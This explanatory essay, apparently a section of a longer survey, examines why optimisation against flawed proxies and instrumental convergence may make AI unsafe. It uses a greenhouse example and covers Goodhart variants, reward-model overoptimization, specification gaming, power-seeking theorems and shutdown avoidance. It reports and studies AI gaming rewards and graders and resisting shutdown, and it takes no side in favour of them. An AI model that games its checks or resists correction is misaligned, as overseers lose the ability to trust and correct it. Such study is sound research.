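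An AI can also stay within set limits and still be unsafe. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies look more like security than safety, because they protect a boundary that somebody has drawn. Rosa's AI could ruin her crop using only the controls it is allowed to use. The paper accepts that restricting dangerous tools can reduce risk, but denies that this is enough to establish safety.

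#### Specification and proof

Another response is to bring back the exact specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI should affect the world only through outputs that a verifier has approved. The verifier would use a model of the world to work out an output's possible effects, and a specification to decide whether those effects were acceptable.

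A proof is a good defense against an AI's search because it can cover every plan at once. If a proof shows that no plan in the model triggers the bug in Rosa's software, the AI cannot find one in the model, whether it examines a thousand plans or a billion. Checking a proof is also easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find which two numbers multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 equals 8,051.

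The weak points are the world model and the specification. If the model is wrong about one plan in a million, a system that searches widely enough may find that plan, with a valid proof that it is safe. Rosa can describe an accounting error exactly, but "do not harm my customers" is much harder to put into mathematics. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that would only design devices, such as computer programs, and provide an understandable theory of how each one works. It would also need a world model to prove a device safe, so it shares this weakness.

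#### Safety cases for AI

Researchers are also adapting the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain why the traditional version doesn't fit. Aircraft builders start with a specification and can usually keep the certified design fixed, while AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it. When a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may also change the model without notice, so the safety case no longer describes what customers are using.

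Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to keep updating the safety case with new test results and reports from use. They also accept arguments by comparison. In one of their examples, the developers of an AI that evaluates bids for government contracts might argue that it is no worse than the officials who did the job before, although probably nobody ever certified those officials. Developers can also argue that a model is unable to do a certain kind of harm, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack. This argument doesn't require knowing the model's goals, but it relies on tests that bring out the model's full ability, and it no longer holds once the model becomes able to do that harm.

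### A difference of kind or of degree?

Several of the difficulties in making AI safe may differ only in degree from those in making aircraft safe, and engineers could address these by doing more of what they already do. Better research could improve their understanding of AI models, and more realistic tests could narrow the gap between testing and use. High stakes also call for more caution, but not necessarily for a new method.

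The failure rate of a planning AI depends partly on how widely it searches and on what it is optimizing for, so a rate measured with random plans can be wrong by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Engineers don't face this problem when they measure how often a pump fails, because the pump doesn't search for conditions in which it would fail. Larger margins and more backups will help only until the search gets strong enough to find failures they don't cover.

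The second claim is therefore right about aircraft and bridges, which *Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned* uses as its comparisons. An AI that searches widely and can score better by exploiting a flaw than by doing its job differs from them in kind. The claim would be wrong about engineering as a whole, because security engineers have faced the same kind of problem for decades. It would also be wrong about much of AI. For example, a program that estimates tomorrow's temperature doesn't search through plans, and ordinary reliability testing suits it well.

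Rosa can protect her accounts by fixing bugs, which makes exploits rarer, or by limiting how many plans the AI examines. But a more powerful search can undo the benefit of fixing most of the bugs, and limiting the search also makes the AI worse at finding cheap deliveries. A measure on which cheating scores badly would be better, because a more thorough search would then make the AI less likely to cheat.

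## Why does stronger optimisation make a slightly wrong goal worse?

The bug in Rosa's accounting software was a single flaw in a measure that otherwise worked. Most proxies, such as exams, customer ratings or trial plots of tomatoes, are slightly wrong about nearly everything, and people use them because they are roughly right on average. A proxy like this may work well for years and then fail when somebody starts picking whatever scores highest.

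This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse when people use them for control. A popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned* treats the law and instrumental convergence as the two main sources of danger. But we can't tell from the law how much harm to expect. The top-scoring option may be merely less good than it looks, or it may be a disaster, depending on why the measure and the goal differ.

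### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates them with height and basketball skill, which tend to go together.

- **Regressional:** choosing by the proxy also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player, who is only 6 ft 3.
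- **Extremal:** very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the old relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11, needed leg braces to walk.
- **Causal:** somebody raises the proxy in a way that has no effect on the goal. A boy who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall, so he practises basketball.
- **Adversarial:** somebody with a different goal learns what the proxy is and games it. Hopeful players lie about their height.

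The causal form doesn't arise when people only choose among existing options. For example, a coach who wants tall people can find them by recruiting good basketball players, even though training players won't make them grow. The regressional form is the mildest, but it is always present because no measure is exact.

### A disappointing choice can still be a good one

Suppose Rosa grows hundreds of tomato varieties in small plots and scores each by its crop. The score is the variety's true value plus luck, such as a patch of good soil. Both are normally distributed (they follow the bell curve) around an average of 0 with a variance of 1, and they are independent. One variety scores 4. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for what she should expect:

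expected true value = score × variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of luck)

= 4 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 2

Half of the score was luck, so next year's crop will probably disappoint her. But a true value of 2 still beats about 98 per cent of varieties, and the chance that she has picked a below-average one is only about 1 in 430. She can also predict the disappointment and halve every score in advance. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call this form of Goodhart's law the easiest to beat because it can be corrected in this way (*Embedded Agency*).

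Searching harder still helps her. She needs about 430 varieties to expect one with a score of 4 or more. With a million varieties, the top score would be about 6.9 and its expected true value about 3.4. The gap between the two is larger than before, but the expected true value is also higher, so she should still plant the top scorer. If all errors were like this, stronger optimisation would make people more disappointed but never worse off.

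### When rare large errors take over

Now suppose Rosa's scores are exact, except that one record in 1,000 is a typing mistake unrelated to the variety. The mistyped numbers are always at least 1, and the chance that one exceeds *x* is 1/*x*². She keeps every variety that scores above some threshold.

| Threshold | Share of kept records that are typing mistakes | Average true value of kept varieties |
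|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 8% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 66% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.04 |

Raising the threshold improves her selection up to about 3 and then makes it worse. Only about three in ten million varieties have a true value above 5, so typing mistakes outnumber them by more than 100 to one, and selecting at that threshold works about as well as choosing at random.

This case differs from the earlier one in the tail of the errors, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of Rosa's typing mistakes, thins out more slowly than any exponential curve, whereas a normal distribution thins out much faster. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version for errors that are independent of the true value and add to it. If the errors have a light enough tail and the true value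 has no upper limit, raising the threshold raises the expected true value without limit. If the errors have a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected true value falls back to the average for options chosen at random. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although it leaves Rosa no worse off than if she had never run her trial.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that a higher score can even go with a lower true value. This happens among the top scorers when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

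Developers often train a language model to earn a high score from a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Kwa and colleagues studied a common safeguard, which is to penalise the language model for moving too far from where it started. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and trained models give to the same answers. When scores are heavy-tailed, the penalty may not help. If one answer in 10,000 scores 1,000,000, the model's average score rises by 100, even if it behaves exactly as before the rest of the time. The divergence stays tiny, provided such answers were not too rare to begin with.

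Kwa and colleagues then looked at two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores and found no scores large enough to worry about. So this failure probably isn't common in reward models like those, and developers can rule it out by capping the reward. But the proof that light tails are safe assumes that errors are independent, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice.

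### What the measure leaves out

A proxy can also fail without any random error. *The technical alignment problem* retells a story in which a Soviet factory earned a bonus for the number of shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, so it made huge numbers of tiny children's shoes. The count was accurate, but it left out size, and the factory could make more shoes from the same leather by making them smaller.

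Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about this kind of omission. They assume the following.

- People care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each.
- The attributes compete for shared resources, so at the limit nobody can raise one without lowering another.
- A robot receives a fixed objective that covers some of the attributes but not all, and it keeps improving that objective as far as the limit allows.
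- Trade-offs eventually stop being worthwhile. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall to a sufficiently low level.

Under these assumptions, the robot eventually lowers people's welfare below any given level, no matter which attributes the designers leave out or which algorithm the robot uses.

Their own example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total benefit is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue plus engagement, which are easier to measure. The table shows what happens from one possible starting point, assuming that none of the four numbers can fall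 below zero.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later still | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first half of this is a real improvement, because the site had too little revenue and engagement. A designer who watched only the early results would conclude that the proxy works. The system then undoes the improvement in the second half, and the last tiny gain in the proxy reduces the benefit by nearly two units. The damage stops at 14.1 only because diversity and well-being can't drop below zero.

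When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relax their assumptions, they also find that every gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain if the robot must leave the omitted attributes exactly as it found them. In the table, though, holding diversity and well-being at 7 uses up so much attention that the system can't improve anything. It is also hard to tell a robot to preserve things that nobody has listed.

The other option is to let people change the objective as the robot works. This doesn't help if the robot might destroy something valuable for a trivial gain, since the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. It can help if the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only to get more of what its objective covers. People can then point the robot at whatever currently matters most, let it make a small change and choose again. This guarantees an improvement at each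 step as long as some attributes matter more than others and the robot doesn't change the world faster than people can react. In the table, they would stop it at 20. People must also still be able to correct the robot, which it might have reasons to prevent.

A proxy can go badly wrong without omitting anything large. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a designer who gives a small reward for an instrumental goal, perhaps as encouragement. Suppose reaching the final goal earns 100, but the agent then spends about 1,000 steps on ordinary life before it can try again. Pursuing the final goal therefore earns an average of about 0.1 per step, while waiting at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. A weak agent might still reach the final goal by accident, but an agent that maximises average reward will wait at the instrumental goal for ever, one step short of what the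 designer wanted.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a model in which an agent chooses among a very large range of outcomes. The agent's performance is catastrophic with high probability, according to the summary of the result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

### Curves that rise and then fall

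Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices, then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded the scores from both reward models throughout.

They used two methods. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself to score better. They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and fitted a curve for the true reward R under each method:

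- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

Here *a* describes the early gain and *b* how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Their values differ between the two methods. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n reward is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 at d = 2.5, and falls to zero at d = 5. The reinforcement learning curve bends down more gently, because log d grows more slowly than d.

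Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They attribute the fall mostly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the examples used to train a proxy, so the proxy scores longer answers higher even when they are already far too long.

More capable systems do not always exploit a proxy more. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), expecting the larger one to over-optimise sooner. Both reached their best true reward at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between the proxy's score and the true one. The larger model started out better and had less to gain. Enlarging the proxy, however, clearly reduced over-optimisation.

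So making the judge more capable helped, and making the judged model more capable did little harm, though that comparison covers only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also caution that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so the curves might not hold for models that can.

### A car that never merges

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulations (road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game), using nine slightly wrong rewards in total. They varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of their networks, but also through longer training, finer control and better information. For five of the nine rewards, more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of those cases, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size.

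In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car that had to join a busy highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road and leave it there.

Suppose there are 20 cars, each with ten miles to go. If the car merges, they all drive at 55 miles an hour and arrive in about 11 minutes. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 60, so the average speed is 57 and the reward is higher. But the average journey then takes 12.5 minutes, even if the stranded passenger is stuck for only an hour.

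In most of the simulations, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, even where agents went on to exploit the difference, so a designer who checked the correlation beforehand would have been reassured. The abrupt changes also make it hard to extrapolate from smaller agents, since nothing in the small networks' behaviour suggested that larger ones would park the car.

Four of the nine rewards did not cause this damage. In one version of the Atari game, for example, larger agents flew better and scored higher on both measures. Whether extra capability hurts therefore depends on whether the agent can find a strategy that is better for the proxy but worse for people. Gao and colleagues' larger language model may not have searched any more widely than the smaller one, which would explain why it did not over-optimise more.

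### What later experiments changed

Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train a language model directly on people's choices. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits this method, so the problem persists without a separate reward model.

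Aouad and colleagues asked how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of data. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from and K is the divergence from the starting model. Once K passes log M, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. They tested how the gain depends on data by using a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and training proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well. It also implies that data is an expensive remedy, because 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only about 40 per cent.

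The evidence on capable agents has become more mixed since Pan and colleagues' experiments. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put language models into small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Training raised the visible reward but did not improve safety, and using larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, did not help. *SpecBench* (2026) compared how well AI models' programs did on visible tests and on tests hidden from the models. Nearly all the models passed most of the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden test results, but none eliminated it.

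These results are compatible. Pan and colleagues' traffic agent knew nothing about roads beyond what it had learned from its reward. A strong coding model has been trained on a great deal of human writing and can often work out what a program is for. In *SpecBench*, understanding a program's purpose also helped models write programs that worked.

### Can an AI just work out what people meant?

One objection to this argument is that Goodhart's law may be a problem only for systems too stupid to understand what people want. A programmer who asks a modern coding assistant to remove the memory leaks from a file will seldom get back an empty file, although an empty file has no leaks, because the assistant understands the request.

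In *The technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes replies that understanding a goal is different from adopting it. He borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created humanity and explain that they meant us to eat our children. We would understand them perfectly but have no wish to comply.

The greenhouse controller is rewarded in training for the amount of red its camera sees. Knowing that Rosa wants ripe tomatoes doesn't change that reward. If growing them earns 60 and switching on a red lamp earns 100, training will still favour the lamp whenever the controller tries it. Knowing what Rosa wants may even help the controller guess when she will come to check.

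Rosa could instead reward the controller for doing what she meant. Its understanding would then help, because she could point to an idea it already has instead of teaching it from nothing. But she would have to judge whether it had done what she meant, so her judgement would become the proxy. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand whose human raters wanted it to grasp a ball. They rewarded what they saw, so the hand learned to look as if it was grasping the ball.

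*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures a related kind of knowledge, how well language models understand what an automatic grader will accept. In three model families, the versions trained to follow instructions scored higher than the versions without that training. In Llama 3, the score rose from 0.65 to 0.82. Safety training seemed to keep some of the models from using this knowledge. So a model can know how to fool its grader without doing it, but developers have to train it not to.

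Byrnes thinks today's chatbots follow instructions sensibly because they get most of their ability from imitating people. He expects this to fail for systems that learn mainly by trial and error, since people want those systems to find solutions nobody has thought of, which can include loopholes. That is a fair warning, but a system could begin by imitating people and then learn from a judge that also understands what they want. Gao and colleagues' results for larger proxies give some reason to hope that better judges would help.

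Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this idea on creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained language models to judge pairs of stories, using a larger model's verdicts as the standard. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the standard more often than judges that answered at once. But when they used the judges to train other models to write, the judges that answered at once produced better writers at their peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. With one reasoning judge, the writer's rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501 as training went on. Larger judges produced better writers when they answered at once, even if the judge was already bigger than the writer, but the benefit of size was less consistent for reasoning judges.

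The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, the experiment exposes a weakness in the usual way of choosing a judge. Raychev and colleagues had measured the judges' accuracy on existing human-written stories, but the writer models kept producing new ones. A judge can understand ordinary stories very well and still be wrong about those a model writes to get a high rating from it.

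## Do agents with different goals end up seeking power and avoiding shutdown?

A slightly wrong goal does limited harm if people can correct it. Rosa can retrain or switch off a greenhouse controller that has learned to turn on red lamps, unless the controller has a reason to stop her. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, a capable agent would have such a reason for almost any goal, because it can't pursue its goal once it is switched off.

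The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued early on, in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), that agents with different goals would tend to protect themselves. He also argued that more space, time, matter and energy would help with almost any goal, since all computation and physical action uses them. Fourie's *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* also lists self-improvement and better technology among the instrumental goals that this literature proposes.

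The reference entry *Instrumental convergence* uses the example of explorers who find giant metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. They can't tell whether the builders made cars or computers, but they can guess that somebody built the structure for a purpose, since moving matter and energy efficiently would help make either.

The entry also limits the thesis. An agent has reason to pursue a means only if it beats the alternatives. A $20,000 ticket to San Francisco would get a traveller there, but hardly anybody would buy it if another seller charged $400. An agent that avoids side effects, and whose goal takes only a small, bounded effort, may be an exception and gather no more resources than it needs. The thesis is about what most possible agents would do by default, so it doesn't predict what any particular laboratory will build.

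### Useful, pursued and pursued too far

Bostrom's 2012 definition of instrumental convergence moves in a single sentence from what would help an agent to what the agent is likely to do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help agents to reach a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will probably pursue power.
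- They will probably pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

An agent with several goals may reject a very useful means because it conflicts too much with its other goals. Thorstad is sure that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people similarly want some money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

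The case for catastrophe depends on the strongest of these claims, which a small misalignment isn't enough to support. An AI that shared people's values but cared slightly too much about green tea would be misaligned, yet it would still consider the loss of human control a very bad outcome.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the thesis a mathematical form. An agent chooses actions to move between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. Later rewards may count for less, depending on a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. When γ is close to 1, the agent values rewards in the distant future almost as much as rewards at the next step.

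They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward, then averages the difference over many possible reward functions. The factor at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

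Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

A small example shows how this applies to shutdown. Rosa's robot can let her switch it off, or it can stay on and settle permanently in the greenhouse, the orchard or the workshop. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 0, to these four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, so staying on is best in the other 18, or three-quarters. If Rosa instead draws all four rewards at random from the same range, the probability that staying on is best is also three-quarters.

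The proof starts with any assignment of rewards in which shutdown is best. Swapping shutdown's reward with the greenhouse's, the orchard's or the workshop's makes staying on best instead, so staying on is best in three assignments for every one in which shutdown is best. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, it would be best in 99 per cent of assignments.

The general theorem compares two actions. Suppose the futures open to the agent after the first action include a relabelled copy of those open to it after the second, and the agent can't reach these futures any other way. Then the first action, which keeps more options open, is optimal for at least half of the relabellings on which the two actions differ. This holds for any starting reward function and any discount rate.

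Exact copies are rare in complicated environments, so Turner and colleagues also prove a result for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Such agents tend not to end up in any one state. They can pass through most states on the way to somewhere else, but they can't leave shutdown, so they tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Escaping is therefore better under most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

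An optimal agent doesn't always take the path to more power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one path leads to a junction with three final destinations and another leads directly to a junction with two of the three. The larger junction gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is a detour for an agent that wants one of the two destinations that both junctions reach, so the direct path is best two times in three.

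They caution that trained AI systems are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that agents choose optimally. They require only that the decision-making be *retargetable*, which roughly means that whenever some setting leads the agent to choose shutdown, rearranging that setting leads it to choose something else. For example, an agent meets this condition if its setting is a number from one to six and it chooses shutdown only on a one, but not if it chooses shutdown on every number. The result still counts possible settings without accounting for how likely developers are to produce each one.

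### Counting the outcomes differently

Thorstad tests the theorem by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent can move around inside Dreamland but never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep.

Suppose Rosa's off switch sends the robot to a Dreamland with nine states, in each of which it counts a different animal. There are now 12 outcomes, and the nine in Dreamland are harmless. If Rosa draws all 12 rewards at random in the same way, the highest is in Dreamland three times out of four, so the robot should give up its work that often. This reverses the earlier result, although nothing has changed in the greenhouse, orchard or workshop.

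Turner could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then developers could make shutdown resistance a much less serious threat by adding harmless states. This is hard to believe, because a robot that wants ripe tomatoes gains nothing from a choice of nine animals to count. A developer therefore couldn't rely on Dreamland to keep the robot from resisting shutdown.

The other reply is that a sophisticated agent would see Dreamland's nine states as much the same. If they always earn the same reward, they count as one outcome, and staying on is again best in three cases out of four. Thorstad finds this reply attractive, but points out that it gives up the way of counting that produced the original result. Someone now has to decide which outcomes differ enough to count separately. If the robot didn't care where it worked, the greenhouse, orchard and workshop would also count as one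 outcome, and staying on would be best only half the time.

A better defence is that most goals people give to AI systems concern the world outside the machine, and a machine usually has less influence on that world when it is off. A robot that wants tomatoes picked has a reason to stay on whether shutdown is counted as one state or nine. This is close to Omohundro's original argument, and Dreamland doesn't undermine it. But it assumes something about what the agent wants, and the theorem was meant to avoid such assumptions.

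### From possible goals to the goal an agent has

Even a correct count of possible rewards may reveal little about one agent. Thorstad imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. He values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign those numbers to the four acts, 18 make a crime the best choice. That doesn't give him a 75 per cent chance of committing one, because his values came from his upbringing and weren't assigned at random. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the percentage without making him more dangerous.

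Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They write that people should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking if they know nothing else about it, but that designers usually try to specify a good one. They add that finding a reward function that doesn't favour bad kinds of power-seeking may still be hard. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't measure how hard it is.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to bring the theorem closer to trained systems. They assume that the agent learns a reward function that produces the right behaviour in every state it visited in training, and that all such reward functions are equally likely. The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. If it cares enough about the future, swapping two rewards turns each learned reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours carrying on. The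 agent is less likely to shut down when it could reach more states by carrying on.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites this work alongside Turner's and concludes that power-seeking is "proven or measured" wherever proof and measurement are currently possible. But the proof depends on treating the reward functions as equally likely. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) compares this to assuming that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes has learned nothing about stealing an albino snake. Modern AI systems learn general features such as theft and ownership, and often apply them correctly to new cases.

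His objection defeats the assumption of equal chances, but it doesn't show that a system will generalise as its developers want. The controller that learned to pursue redness also generalised to new tomatoes, but it used the wrong feature. How a system treats shutdown in a new situation depends on what it learned in training about similar ones. Thorstad agrees that it could help to give systems more experience of shutdown requests during training.

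Thorstad also doubts that a superintelligence would badly misunderstand its instructions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined one that gives everybody tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused, giving moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it understood the problem, but weaker evidence of what a more capable agent would do if it could act on its plans.

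Thorstad's remaining objection is that avoiding shutdown is different from taking over the world. As Turner uses the term, an agent seeks power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve a range of goals, and it could do that in order to save whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at others' expense.

### When more power is clearly better

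Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to keep what is right in the thesis without relying on Turner's model. On his account, an agent has more power when it can set the probabilities of the possible outcomes over a wider range. An agent that can only flip a fair coin between two outcomes has less power than one that can make either outcome certain or choose any probability in between.

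He then considers a "random agent", an expected utility maximiser whose goals are unknown. He assumes only that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes, that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it values, and that no set of goals is ruled out in advance. If one option gives this agent everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it, because the extra possibilities might help and can be ignored if they don't. If the option widens the range of possibilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and may accept some disadvantage or risk to get it.

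Survival roughly fits this description, because a living agent could usually produce about the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information fits too, because an agent can act as if it had never received it.

However, most real choices involve a trade-off, and we often can't rank the options by how much power they give. For example, suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two offers. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it choose one outcome and makes that outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows the chance of a good outcome for two agents, one that dislikes only one outcome and one that likes only one.

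| | Rule out one outcome | Triple the odds of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine good outcomes, one bad | 100% | 92% |
| One good outcome, nine bad | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please prefers an offer that protects it from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers an offer that improves its chance of the best. Ranking the two offers by power can't predict both choices. Tarsney proves more generally that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose, unless we know more about where their goals come from.

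The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. An agent might still not try for it. Suppose success is worth 1, failure 0 and leaving things alone 0.6. The agent should try only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If leaving things alone is worth 0.95, the chance must be above 95 per cent. So the thesis is most predictive for agents that expect to do badly otherwise and have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It is much less predictive where many strong parties limit each other's power and seeking more has serious drawbacks.

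One agent can gain power without others losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power starts to come at another's expense. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others would itself be a convergent goal.

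Gallow's "Instrumental Divergence" is more sceptical. According to Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Gallow finds that if we assume little about an AI's designers, the only convergent goals are keeping options open, keeping one's current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Power over people is not one of them, and disempowering humans might even close off options, since it could leave an agent with fewer others to deal with.

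Gallow also warns that a definition can make the thesis true but uninteresting. If power just means being able to pursue one's ends without sacrificing anything, then of course it is useful. Tarsney replies that his own results are simple but not empty, because they predict that agents will sometimes make sacrifices to gain more power. His results are compatible with Gallow's. An agent with a wider range of possibilities is better off by its own standards, but removing people from control is only one way to try to widen that range, and it may close off other possibilities. Tarsney also states that he hasn't argued that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

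### Dangerous plans or dangerous planners?

Some people who worry about AI think the focus on goals misses the point. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued in 2023 that the danger is in the plans. His example is a plan picked at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with shorter ones more likely. We know only that it would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as a fast computer emulation of a whole human brain. Bensinger thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everybody. On this view, it wouldn't matter much what the AI wanted, because most plans that work for such a hard task are dangerous.

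Turner has since replied that this differs from instrumental convergence, which is about what most goals would favour, whereas Bensinger's claim is about most successful plans for one goal. Turner also argues that both claims need assumptions about the AI's "psychology", by which he means anything that affects how it chooses. If a hallway has apples behind a one-way door at one end and bananas behind a one-way door at the other, the layout prevents a person from getting both but doesn't determine which door they take. Similarly, picking plans at random with a preference for short ones is already an assumption about how an AI picks plans.

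Suppose that 99 per cent of the plans that would finish some difficult project are dangerous. An AI that takes the first successful plan it finds will choose a dangerous one 99 times in 100. An AI that rejects dangerous plans and keeps looking will find a safe one about 10 per cent of the time if it can examine only ten successful plans, and more than 99 per cent of the time if it can examine 500. Turner calls the loss in the chance of success from rejecting dangerous plans the *alignment tax*. Here it is about 90 percentage points with ten plans and less than one with 500.

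Turner is right that the share of dangerous plans doesn't determine what an AI will do. But the calculation also shows why Bensinger's point matters. The careful AI has to recognise danger reliably, and somebody has to build an AI that accepts a lower chance of success. If no safe plan exists, the AI can avoid danger only by abandoning the task. Turner allows that training an AI very hard to succeed might by default produce one that selects dangerous plans, partly because there are so many. Evidence from trained systems bears on this claim, since it is partly about training.

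### Shutdown tests on language models

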